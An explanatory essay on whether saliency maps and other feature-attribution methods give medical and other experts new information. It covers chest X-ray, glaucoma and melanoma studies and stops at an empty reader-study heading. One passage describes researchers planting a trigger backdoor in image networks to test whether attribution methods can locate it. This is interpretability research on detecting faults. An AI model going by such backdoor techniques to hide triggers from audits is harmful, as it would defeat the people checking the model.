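# Whether feature-attribution explanations tell experts anything they could not already say

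## What a feature attribution says, and what would count as adding to an expert's account

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output for a particular input. Each method scores the parts of the input by their influence on that output. Much of the work concerns classifiers, models that assign an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. For images, software usually draws the scores as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. Developers use these maps to look for faults in their models, and clinicians use them in decisions about patients (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023, *Saliency Cards*).

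Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole and a classifier labels it malignant. The heat map is red over the mole and blue over the surrounding skin, and the dermatologist says she could have pointed there herself. Surgeons made a similar complaint in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, which compared several ways of presenting a system's output. Saliency maps received the lowest mean score. One surgeon objected that the map "focuses more on the most obvious anatomical delineations" and less on the neighbouring areas, where an operation is most dangerous.

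Whether the dermatologist's remark holds in general depends on what the scores measure and what would count as new information to an expert.

### Computing the scores

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution method as a function $g$ that takes a model $f$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a list of scores $(a_1, \dots, a_d)$, where $a_i$ measures the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $f(x)$. Infinitely many lists would fit this definition, because a single prediction can be divided among $d$ scores in many ways. Every method therefore needs a further assumption about what "contribution" means, and two reasonable methods can give different scores for the same prediction.

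The simplest idea is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, whose score for class $c$ on image $I$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. There the size of each weight is the importance of the pixel that it multiplies. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score:

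$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A single backward pass through the network computes the derivatives of the score with respect to every pixel value. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and the saliency map keeps the largest absolute value. A bright spot therefore marks a pixel to which the score is sensitive, but the viewer cannot tell whether raising that pixel's value would raise or lower the score.

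A gradient can give an input no credit for a change that the input caused. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. A gradient map of an image also holds only for that exact image. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

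Pixel gradients also tend to make noisy pictures. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) avoids this by working deeper inside the network. A convolutional network turns an image into successive stacks of small grids, called channels. Each channel responds to some pattern and roughly records where in the image it occurs. Grad-CAM uses the last of these stacks, in three steps.

1. Compute the derivative of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell $A^k_{ij}$ of every channel $k$.
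2. Average those derivatives over the $Z$ cells of each channel, which gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

3. Add the channels together, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose one channel has the value 4 in its top-left cell and a weight of 0.5, another has the value 3 in its bottom-right cell and a weight of −0.2, and all other cells are zero. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −0.6 at the bottom right. ReLU turns the −0.6 into zero, so the map highlights only the top left and does not show the evidence against the class. On the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map had 14 by 14 cells and was stretched to cover the whole photograph.

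Two other methods recur in the literature. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a linear model with few features to the classifier's predictions near one input and reports the linear model's coefficients. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's total by the feature's change in value from the baseline.

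A small function shows how these scores behave. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2 + 3x_1$ and take the input (1, 2), where the output is 2 + 3 = 5. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 + 3 = 5$, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 = 1$. A common method turns these slopes into shares of the output by multiplying each one by its input, which gives 5 × 1 = 5 and 1 × 2 = 2. The shares add up to 7, but the output is only 5. The extra 2 comes from the product $x_1x_2$, which depends on both inputs, because the method credits its full value of 2 to each of them.

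Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) splits the product evenly and gives 4 and 1. These do add up to the output, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. But the attributions depend on the baseline. With the baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ gets 0, because it no longer differs from its starting value, and $x_2$ gets 2. Boggust and colleagues give a medical example. Black is the usual baseline for images, but black pixels in an X-ray can indicate a fracture, and the method would then score the fracture as unimportant.

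The scores of 4 and 1 rank the inputs by influence, but even with a sensible baseline, nobody could work out from them that the function multiplies its inputs.

### Where and what

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) objects that the common description of a saliency map, as showing where the model looked, leaves out what the model does with that part of the image. Red over a mole could mean that the model responded to a ragged border, an uneven colour, a large diameter, or a hair lying across the skin. A dermatologist fills in whichever of these her training suggests. If the map then seems to support her judgment, a good part of that support comes from her own interpretation.

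Bird species often differ in colour or markings, but much less in where the head is. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heat maps for bird classifiers usually highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. The maps are almost identical, so a birdwatcher can't learn from them whether the classifier relied on colour, texture or the shape of a body part. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, Grad-CAM. It easily locates the cat in a photograph, but the map is too coarse to show why the network calls it a "tiger cat". When they combine the map with a finer pixel-level method, stripes and pointed ears appear, though a person still has to recognise them.

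*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested whether people could tell from saliency maps what a network relied on. The experiment used networks that classified captioned pictures, and the experimenters had established whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption. They showed the maps to 50 people on a crowdsourcing site and asked which mattered more. The participants answered correctly 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. For one network that classified taxis, they thought the caption mattered more when the picture did. These were crowd workers with no special knowledge, so the result does not measure what a radiologist would get out of a map. But the question was about as easy as such questions get, with two options that sat in different parts of the image.

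The usefulness of a saliency map also depends on which question it is meant to answer. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that a user may want to know why an image was labelled a husky, why it was labelled a husky and not a shih-tzu, or why it was labelled a dog at all. Highlighted fur could be a good explanation of why the label is husky and not shih-tzu, but useless for explaining why it is dog and not cat. Specialists mostly want to know why a case got one label and not a similar one, because their hard cases are the ones that resemble each other.

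A human-readable feature, by contrast, is a property that people have a word for and can check. "Irregular shape" is a claim about what was there. The dermatologist can dispute it, look for it in another mole, or measure it. Some methods try to supply this missing information. *CRAFT* (2022), for example, extracts recurring visual concepts from a network and then maps where each one occurs.

### The model and the world

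An explanation can give a specialist information about the model, meaning how this particular classifier decides, or information about the world, meaning the subject itself. The classifier's way of deciding may have no basis in the subject.

The difference between learning about a classifier and learning about what it classifies is clearest when the classifier relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the real task. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists surgical staples, skin markings, pen annotations and scanner artefacts among the things that heat maps sometimes highlight. A dermatologist who discovers that her classifier responds to pen marks has learned something she could not have said beforehand, and would be wise to act on it, but she has learned nothing about melanoma. By contrast, a researcher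 whose classifier led her to a real difference between male and female retinas would have learned something about eyes.

People therefore need different things from an explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions in the hope of a discovery. The applicant needs every factor listed to be one that would really change the decision. The scientist can tolerate false leads because she can use what she knows to rule them out, but an omission is worse for her because it may hide a discovery.

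*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper argues that when a decision has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

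This happens with heat maps. Some attribution methods produce similar maps for a trained network and for one with random weights, a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) recounts. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that looks the same for both can hardly be a picture of what the trained one learned. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* describes why doctors might be taken in. Such maps often amount to edge detection, and dermatologists look at the edge of a lesion when they suspect melanoma, so a map that merely traces outlines seems to make clinical sense. (In the study's own experiment most of the techniques missed the borders, and only Grad-CAM found them well.)

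Faithfulness is hard to measure directly. One test is to blank out the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the class score falls, but as Sundararajan and colleagues observe, it may fall only because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. They report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the attribution method's faults from those of the model or the altered data. Nine years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open problem, since the available measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

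Researchers have often resorted to checking attribution maps against human judgement. Simonyan and colleagues entered theirs in a competition to draw boxes around objects, and Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well their maps located the object in the picture. These are reasonable checks that a map is not noise, but a map scores well on them if it marks the place a person would have pointed to.

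A feature-attribution explanation convinces an expert largely by matching what she would have said. A faithful account of something she did not know would look strange to her at first, and so would the output of a broken method. Her reaction is therefore poor evidence of whether the explanation added anything.

### What experts say and what they could say

The dermatologist claimed that she *could* have pointed to the mole, which is weaker than claiming she would have mentioned it unprompted. The difference is large in some trades. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) describes professionals who can tell at a glance whether a day-old chick is male or female, and who claim that in many cases they have no idea how they do it. If an explanation counted as new whenever it contained something experts do not say, almost any explanation would be new to them.

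Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, asked whether such experts have a rule. Professionals sort about a thousand chicks an hour at over 98 per cent accuracy, looking at each bird's genital region for less than half a second. Biederman, a psychologist of perception, had tried on and off for almost two decades to find the difference between the sexes in a published plate of 18 pictures, and had failed. The two then interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. He circled a bead about the size of a pinhead. Once the psychologists knew where to look, they saw that the bead bulged in males and was flat or hollow in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the contrast, and he agreed with it.

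Carlson's circles served as a saliency map here, and they were enough for two outsiders to identify the "what". It helped that the region was tiny and the contrast inside it was simple.

The psychologists then tested the rule by asking 36 students and academics with no experience of chicks to judge the 18 pictures. Half were given an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read, and their score rose from 60.5 per cent correct to 84 per cent. The others tried again without the sheet, and their score fell from 59 per cent to 54. Five professionals scored 72 per cent on the same pictures. The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals, and the picture-by-picture correlation between the two groups rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

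Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that a minute's reading would let their trainees match professionals with years of practice on the job. The professionals did much worse on the pictures than at work, partly because the plate showed mainly rare and difficult types. They are also used to live birds, which they can squeeze gently to make the bead stand out. The novices judged the same 18 pictures before and after learning the rule, and the psychologists had drawn the rule from those pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on other chicks.

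The study does show a gap between the account an expert usually gives and the one that good questions can draw out. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none of the five professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram of the difference in training. A machine that printed the rule in 1987 would have helped beginners a good deal, but it would not have given Carlson information that he lacked.

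### Three tests

A claim that an explanation added something to expert knowledge can face three tests.

One test is to have experts write down, before they see any explanation, which features they use and which others they would expect to matter. The researcher then compares their list with the explanation. The order is important because people who have just heard an answer tend to feel that they knew it all along. The evidence from the chicks suggests that it also helps to have experts mark up real cases and to question them closely about what is inside the marks. This test is not enough on its own, because a faulty attribution method will also pick out features that no expert mentioned.

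Another test is to measure the named feature on held-out data, which researchers use neither to train the model nor to form the hypothesis. If the explanation points to "longer vessels", researchers measure vessels in new images to see whether their length differs between the classes. A heat map alone cannot be tested this way until a person names what it highlights. Researchers should also fix the list of candidate features in advance, because on average one in twenty irrelevant features will pass by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. A pass is evidence that the classes differ in that feature, but it does not show whether the model used it. An explanation that misrepresents the model could still lead a scientist to a real difference by accident.

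The transfer test measures whether people learn anything from explanations that they can later use on their own. One group studies cases with explanations, and a comparison group studies the same cases with only the correct answers. Both groups then judge new cases without explanations or the model.

Requiring new cases guards against explanations that simply give the answer away. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dermatologist judges 75 moles in 100 correctly and a classifier 90. An experimenter shows her a heat map with each mole, and the software happens to draw a vivid map when the classifier's answer is "malignant" and a nearly blank one when it is "benign". She notices the pattern and follows it, so she now gets 90 right. A red or green sticker on each photograph would have produced the same gain of 15, so the gain isn't evidence that the heat maps explained anything to her.

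Information theory makes the mistake easy to state. Let $Y$ be the true diagnosis, $H$ the dermatologist's own judgement and $E$ the explanation. A naive test of added information asks whether

$$I(Y; E \mid H) > 0,$$

which means that $E$ helps to predict $Y$ for somebody who already has $H$. The sticker passes this test whenever the classifier's answers carry anything that her own judgement lacks. Showing the classifier's answer to the comparison group as well would cancel the sticker's advantage, and then any remaining gain comes from the explanation. But that gain may consist only in knowing when to trust this classifier, which is information about the model. On a new mole with no computer in the room, the sticker is worth nothing, whereas "look for an irregular border" still works if it is true.

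Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, built a requirement of this kind into his ranking of learning systems. As *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) summarizes it, a weak system improves its performance from data, and a strong one also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can interpret. An ultra-strong system has to make people measurably better at new cases than they would be after studying examples by themselves. A heat map is not symbolic knowledge in this sense, so a classifier with Grad-CAM would arguably still rank as weak. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) measures comprehension in the same way, by how accurately learners judge unseen cases after studying a machine-written program of logical rules.

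Clear symbolic rules do not always pass either. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai and colleagues, 2020) tested machine-learned rules on people learning simple two-person games. People given rules within a "cognitive window", roughly a limit on the complexity that learners can handle, played significantly better than people who learned alone, while those given rules outside it played significantly worse. The 2025 study compared self-study with explanations from a language model and short explanations by human experts for teaching people how to choose informative examples. The language model's explanations scored well on automatic measures of quality, but this did not lead to better learning.

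Selvaraju and colleagues had a comparable ambition for saliency maps. They wrote that where AI is far stronger than people, as in chess or Go, the purpose of an explanation is for the machine to teach people. Their own experiments with people had more modest aims, such as finding out whether untrained users could tell a stronger network from a weaker one. A specialist is harder to teach than any of these participants because she has already learned most of what ordinary examples can teach her.

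## Chest X-ray heat maps graded against radiologists' outlines

In the CheXlocalize study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, a group led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, Matthew Lungren of Stanford and Adriel Saporta of New York University measured how well saliency maps matched radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays. The radiologists had outlined features such as an enlarged heart, fluid around a lung and the wires of a pacemaker. Part of the motive was to check on the models. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, a heat map could help physicians see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant ones.

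### The outlines and the scores

The researchers trained neural networks of three designs on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The training labels listed the findings on each X-ray but not their positions. The study then compared heat maps with radiologists' outlines for ten findings, including cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), lung lesions, and "support devices" such as pacemakers and tubes.

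Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined every finding on the 668 test X-rays, and the study treated their outlines as the truth. Three other radiologists, with 9 to 18 years of experience, outlined the same findings separately. The human benchmark is how closely their outlines matched the first pair's.

The study tested seven saliency methods. Three were Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients. The others were Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the prediction changes. A heat map fades out gradually and has no border to compare with an outline, so the software kept only the pixels above a threshold. The main score was then intersection over union (IoU), the area that the map $M$ and the radiologists' outline $R$ share, divided by the area that they cover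 together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|M \cup R|}$$

Suppose the outline contains 100 pixels, the map 80, and 60 pixels lie in both. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 60/120 = 0.5. The 40 outlined pixels that the map missed and the 20 it highlighted outside the outline both lower the score. The study also used a more lenient score, the hit rate, which counts a map as a hit whenever its hottest pixel falls inside the outline.

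Grad-CAM with a network called DenseNet121 generally came out best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the human benchmark. The figures for Grad-CAM were:

| | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall against the human benchmark | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| Shortfall for lung lesions, the largest gap | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
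| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The heat maps overlapped least with the radiologists' outlines when findings were small or had complicated shapes. In the researchers' regressions, the predicted IoU was 0.57 higher for the largest examples of a finding than for the smallest, and 0.43 lower for the most elongated examples than for the least elongated. The researchers suspect this is partly because the maps are coarse. On an X-ray that is usually about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell of Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid covers a square about 143 pixels across. A lesion 50 pixels across would fill about an eighth of that square, so before any smoothing, a map with one hot cell in exactly the right place would have an IoU of only about 0.12.

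Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, consolidation and atelectasis (the partial collapse of a lung). Its IoU for consolidation was 128 per cent higher than theirs, but that gap reflects the benchmark as much as Grad-CAM. Radiologists use some judgment about where a hazy patch ends, and even their best average IoU, for cardiomegaly, was 0.72, so an IoU well below 1 can reflect ordinary disagreement about a border. The hit rate avoids most of this problem, and Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding.

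### A poor map or a poor model

A map can score low because the network relied on something irrelevant and the map showed this correctly. The network may instead have relied on the lesion and the map misrepresented it, or both may have gone wrong. The CheXlocalize researchers say it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell from the score which of these happened. They worry most that someone might reject a sound model because of a bad map, and they advise against using saliency maps to judge which parts of an image a model relies on.

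The results for support devices show the difficulty. The network recognised these very well, with an AUROC of 0.969. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Yet the map's IoU was only 0.163, and its hottest pixel fell on a device 35.5 per cent of the time. Grad-CAM may draw thin tubes badly, or the network may need only a short stretch of tube or some other cue that tends to accompany one.

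High scores are ambiguous too, although the study does not pursue this. The heart is one of the largest shapes on a chest X-ray, so a method that picked out large, prominent shapes would overlap with many outlines of enlarged hearts, whatever the network had used to make its prediction.

### What a perfect score would mean

Suppose a second map highlights 80 pixels, all outside the same 100-pixel outline, and they contain a real sign of the disease that no radiologist has noticed. The IoU is 0/180 = 0, and the map counts as a miss in the hit rate. A map that highlighted a printed label in the corner of the film would get the same scores. A map gets an IoU of 1 only if it reproduces the radiologists' outline exactly, in which case it adds no information about location to what they drew.

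Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines is the right test for some purposes. The CheXlocalize researchers note that many large vendors of X-ray software use heat maps to show doctors where the disease is, and a map that misses the lesion is no use for that. But as a test of explanations the comparison is circular, because it assumes that the radiologist has already marked everything worth marking.

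An outline also marks where the disease is, which may not be where the evidence is. The researchers give the example of a pneumothorax, which radiologists detect partly by the lack of normal lung pattern towards the edge of the chest. A model could likewise use the absence of a pattern, and it is hard to say what a heat map should then highlight.

Clinical reviews still recommend comparing heat maps with experts' outlines. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* considers heat maps most useful when they correspond to features that endoscopists already know, such as brownish areas or irregular small vessels. It warns that a map can be persuasive without being faithful to the model, so it recommends validating maps against experts' annotations of the lesion and testing whether they stay stable when the image changes slightly. But comparing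 maps with annotations measures plausibility, so a map that misrepresents the model would pass that comparison if it happened to land on the lesion.

### The case that attributions repeat human judgement

The strongest form of the objection to attribution maps is that if a map matches what the radiologist expected, she learns nothing new about the disease and may trust the model more than it deserves. If the map doesn't match, she can't tell a discovery from a shortcut or a faulty method, so she sensibly ignores it and also learns nothing.

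Several critics have made parts of this argument. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that the viewer supplies the meaning of the highlighted region, as the dermatologist did with the red patch over the mole. Babic and colleagues, in a 2021 *Science* article summarised in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call the result "ersatz understanding", meaning that people falsely believe they understand the model better. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* adds that the risk is particularly high when a map agrees with clinical intuition, because the agreement can hide a fragile model.

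These critics are concerned with how people read maps. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) raised a more basic doubt about whether some maps depend on the model at all. In their weight-randomisation test, some methods produced much the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights.

The result does not hold for every method in every setting. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, ran the test on nine methods and 20 networks that diagnosed glaucoma, an eye disease. The correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was never much above 0.25, so all nine methods passed. The group then changed the labels on half of the training images and retrained the networks. Guided backpropagation and ScoreCAM still gave fairly similar maps on some networks, with correlations of up to 0.75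 for guided backpropagation, so the group dropped both methods. Passing such tests shows that a map depends on what the network learned, but the map could still describe it wrongly.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues that a map is unlikely to show people anything novel if it is no better than the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any access to the network. He bases this on pictures that Adebayo and colleagues published. Some of the maps missed the features that seemed important, and the better ones did not look obviously superior to the edge detector's output.

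Casper and his co-authors also tested this without relying on experts. They planted a fault in image networks so that a small patch in the image, called a trigger, caused a wrong answer. They therefore knew the cause of each error. They compared 16 attribution methods by the average pixel-by-pixel difference between each map and the trigger's true position. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, which somewhat weakens the comparison with edge detectors. But only one, a simple occlusion method from 2013, consistently beat a blank map.

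A blank map is surprisingly hard to beat. If a trigger covers 1 per cent of the image, a blank map is wrong only on that 1 per cent, so its average error is 0.01. A map that marks half of the trigger correctly and adds faint noise elsewhere may score worse, though a person would find it far more useful. Casper acknowledges that a map can score worse than a blank one and still be informative. He also mentions one case in which attributions taught people something new about a model. In Ziegler and colleagues (2022), scores on individual words helped people rewrite texts so that a language classifier misclassified them, though this took a lot of human effort.

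### Agreement as information about the model

The dilemma leaves out that the radiologist did not know whether the network used the right region or some hidden cue elsewhere in the X-ray. Suppose a supervisor asks a new trainee why she suspects a collapsed lung, and the trainee points to the correct spot. The supervisor learns something about the trainee, though nothing about collapsed lungs. A map over the right part of the lung could likewise be information about the model, even when it adds nothing about the world.

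This is a good reply, but it works only if the map is faithful, which agreement with an expert cannot establish. It also requires the developer to choose the attribution method without looking at which one agrees best with the experts. A developer who tries seven methods and publishes the map that doctors like best has mostly learned which method they like. The choice matters a good deal because different methods can produce quite different maps for the same network. Sigut and colleagues compared methods on the same networks and found a correlation of 0.94 between the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it, but only 0.40 between the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Grad-CAM and occlusion had low correlations with the other methods and with each other.

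The glaucoma study also tests how far such agreement extends. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve. In a photograph of the retina, the end of this nerve appears as a pale disc with a hollow, called the cup, in the middle. As the disease advances, the cup grows and the rim around it narrows. The rim thins first mainly in its lower and upper parts on the temporal side (towards the temple), and later mainly in the temporal part between them.

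The group divided the disc into six sectors and counted everything outside it as background. For each photograph, they found the sector with the largest share of the map's hottest pixels, first in their own images, which came from the same collection as the training data, and then in three other collections. For photographs that the networks classed as glaucoma, the table gives the share in which each sector came first, averaged over the seven remaining methods and all four network designs. It leaves out two nasal sectors that came first less often. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on diseased and healthy eyes, and the range covers the best network of each design.

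| Images | Balanced accuracy | Temporal | Lower temporal | Upper temporal | Nasal | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's own | 93–97% | 23.1% | 17.2% | 10.3% | 15.9% | 16.6% |
| REFUGE | 85–89% | 21.9% | 14.4% | 7.1% | 17.8% | 23.9% |
| DRISHTI-GS1 | 79–85% | 26.4% | 12.9% | 10.5% | 22.1% | 14.6% |
| G1020 | 50–53% | 25.1% | 10.9% | 7.3% | 16.9% | 28.2% |

On the group's own images, the temporal and lower temporal sectors ranked first most often, roughly as the medical criteria would suggest. On the other collections, the lower temporal sector ranked lower, and the background or the nasal side, which glaucoma damages late, ranked higher. Sigut and colleagues conclude that the agreement with medical standards disappears on other data. The results changed less than this suggests, since the temporal sector stayed first or second in every collection. The G1020 results also deserve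 little weight, because the networks were practically guessing on those images. REFUGE is better evidence for their conclusion, because the networks still classified most of its photographs correctly, yet the background ranked first most often.

A doctor who had seen only the maps from the first collection could reasonably have concluded that the networks judged the rim much as she does. That would have described their behaviour on those images fairly well, but not on photographs from elsewhere. Sigut and colleagues suspect that a network's accuracy on new data is linked to the consistency of its maps, so a change in the maps might warn of a problem. Where diagnoses are available for the new photographs, though, counting the errors reveals the problem without any map. Ghassemi and colleagues likewise call for rigorous validation of medical models, on both internal and outside data, and caution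 against requiring explainability for clinical use.

The highlighted background may not be a mistake. Sigut and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers covered more and more of the retina, starting from the optic disc, until the disc was completely hidden. They concluded that areas outside the disc may hold significant information about glaucoma, for example in the surrounding layers of nerve fibre. If the networks used this information, then the part of the map that disagreed with the standard criteria was where experts could have learned something new. Sigut and colleagues also suggest more mundane explanations, including a bias towards texture in networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and the known weaknesses of gradient methods, but the maps can't show which explanation is correct.

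Opinions differ on whether such leads are worth following. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable. Some supporters of explanations hope that they will reveal unknown biomedical relationships. Opponents answer that a plausible mechanism can mislead doctors for a long time. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because removing as much breast tissue as possible seemed certain to reduce recurrence, and only clinical trials showed that this was false. Blackman and Veerapen reply that some leads will be fruitless and that this is how science works. They add that researchers can also look for unknown relationships by comparing a black box's inputs with its outputs, without an explanation. A heat map that highlights an area outside the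 expert's outline therefore gives researchers a hypothesis to test on held-out data, but they may be able to find other hypotheses with less effort.

### The case for scoring by expert alignment

*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) offers the most considered defence of expert agreement as a yardstick. It argues that an attribution is only as intelligible as the features it scores. A score for a single pixel means nothing to a surgeon, who thinks about organs and other structures, so software should first group the pixels into units that experts recognise. Working with specialists in medicine, cosmology and psychology, the team assembled six datasets to measure how well automatic groupings match such units.

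When experts' features are available as outlines, the benchmark scores each proposed group of pixels by its highest IoU with any of those features. Each pixel then receives the average score of the groups that contain it, or zero if none do, and the final score is the average over all pixels. Suppose an image has four pixels, the expert's features are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and an algorithm proposes the single group {1, 2, 3}. The group's IoU is 2/3 with the first feature and 1/4 with the second, so its score is 2/3. Pixels 1, 2 and 3 each receive 2/3 and pixel 4 receives zero, so the final score is (2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

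For chest X-rays, the expert features were 14 anatomical structures, such as the heart and the left collarbone. The group could not find a dataset with both outlines of these structures and disease labels, so they used another trained model to draw the outlines. Quickshift, which joins neighbouring pixels that look similar, scored highest at 0.342. Treating the whole X-ray as one group scored 0.215, and *CRAFT*, which extracts visual concepts from a network, scored 0.118.

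Quickshift does not use a disease classifier, so its groups contain no information about how a classifier makes its predictions. A high score shows that software has found units that radiologists can name, but a separate attribution method still has to show which of those units the classifier used. Even so, much of the objection to CheXlocalize does not apply to this benchmark, because experts can agree on the units in advance and still be surprised by how much each one matters to the classifier.

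This is clearest in the cosmology dataset, whose images map the distribution of matter in simulated universes. A network estimates two physical constants from these images. Cosmologists already recognise voids (large regions with little matter) and clusters (dense spots). Jin and colleagues want to find out which of these structures most influence the estimates, which the experts' existing vocabulary can't tell them. But their scoring formula favours groups that consist purely of void or purely of cluster, and lowers the score of any group containing pixels that are neither. If the network relied on some third kind of structure, a grouping that isolated it perfectly would score close to zero.

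## Skin-lesion explanations written in dermatologists' own terms

Developers can also build experts' terms into a classifier from the start, so that it explains a diagnosis by naming signs that dermatologists already use. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a review, found 26 papers that used explanations in AI tools for skin cancer. Seventeen used images, most often made with Grad-CAM, and eight used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

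In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that distinguishes melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles) and tested it on 116 clinicians. The system names the signs it detects and outlines where it found each one, so the dermatologist no longer has to guess what the highlighted area is supposed to contain.

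### Training a network on a list of signs

The group compiled a list of 18 signs from the dermatology literature and dermatologists' feedback. Ten count towards melanoma, including grey patterns, thick branched lines and black dots at the edge of the lesion. The other eight, such as having only one pattern and one colour, count towards a nevus.

Fourteen dermatologists then annotated 3,611 photographs taken through a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. They knew the biopsy result for every lesion and explained it by choosing signs from the list and outlining where each one appeared.

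A network trained on these annotations scores each sign, and the software diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two signs of melanoma. This is a form of concept bottleneck model. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, compares such models to a physician who notes that a lesion is asymmetrical and has several colours, then infers melanoma.

The training also shaped the heat maps. It minimised the combined loss

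$$L = L_C + 10\,L_A,$$

where $L_C$ penalises the network for predicting the wrong signs and $L_A$ penalises it when its Grad-CAM map for a sign differs from the dermatologists' outline. The second penalty is one minus the Dice coefficient, a relative of intersection over union. For a map $A$ and an outline $H$, the coefficient is

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap H|}{|A| + |H|}.$$

If a map covers 80 pixels, an outline covers 100, and they share 60, their Dice coefficient is 120/180, or about 0.67, so the penalty is about 0.33.

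The finished network's maps overlapped with regions marked by other clinicians more than an ordinary classifier's maps did (0.48 against 0.39). Chanda and colleagues take this as a first reassurance that the network does not depend on spurious cues. But the training rewarded such overlap, unlike in the CheXlocalize study, so a high overlap is weak evidence that the maps are faithful. The group also tested faithfulness more directly by scrambling the pixels that the maps marked as important and measuring how much the network's scores changed.

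The constraint did not cost any accuracy. The network had a balanced accuracy of 81 per cent, against 80 for the ordinary classifier.

### The reader study

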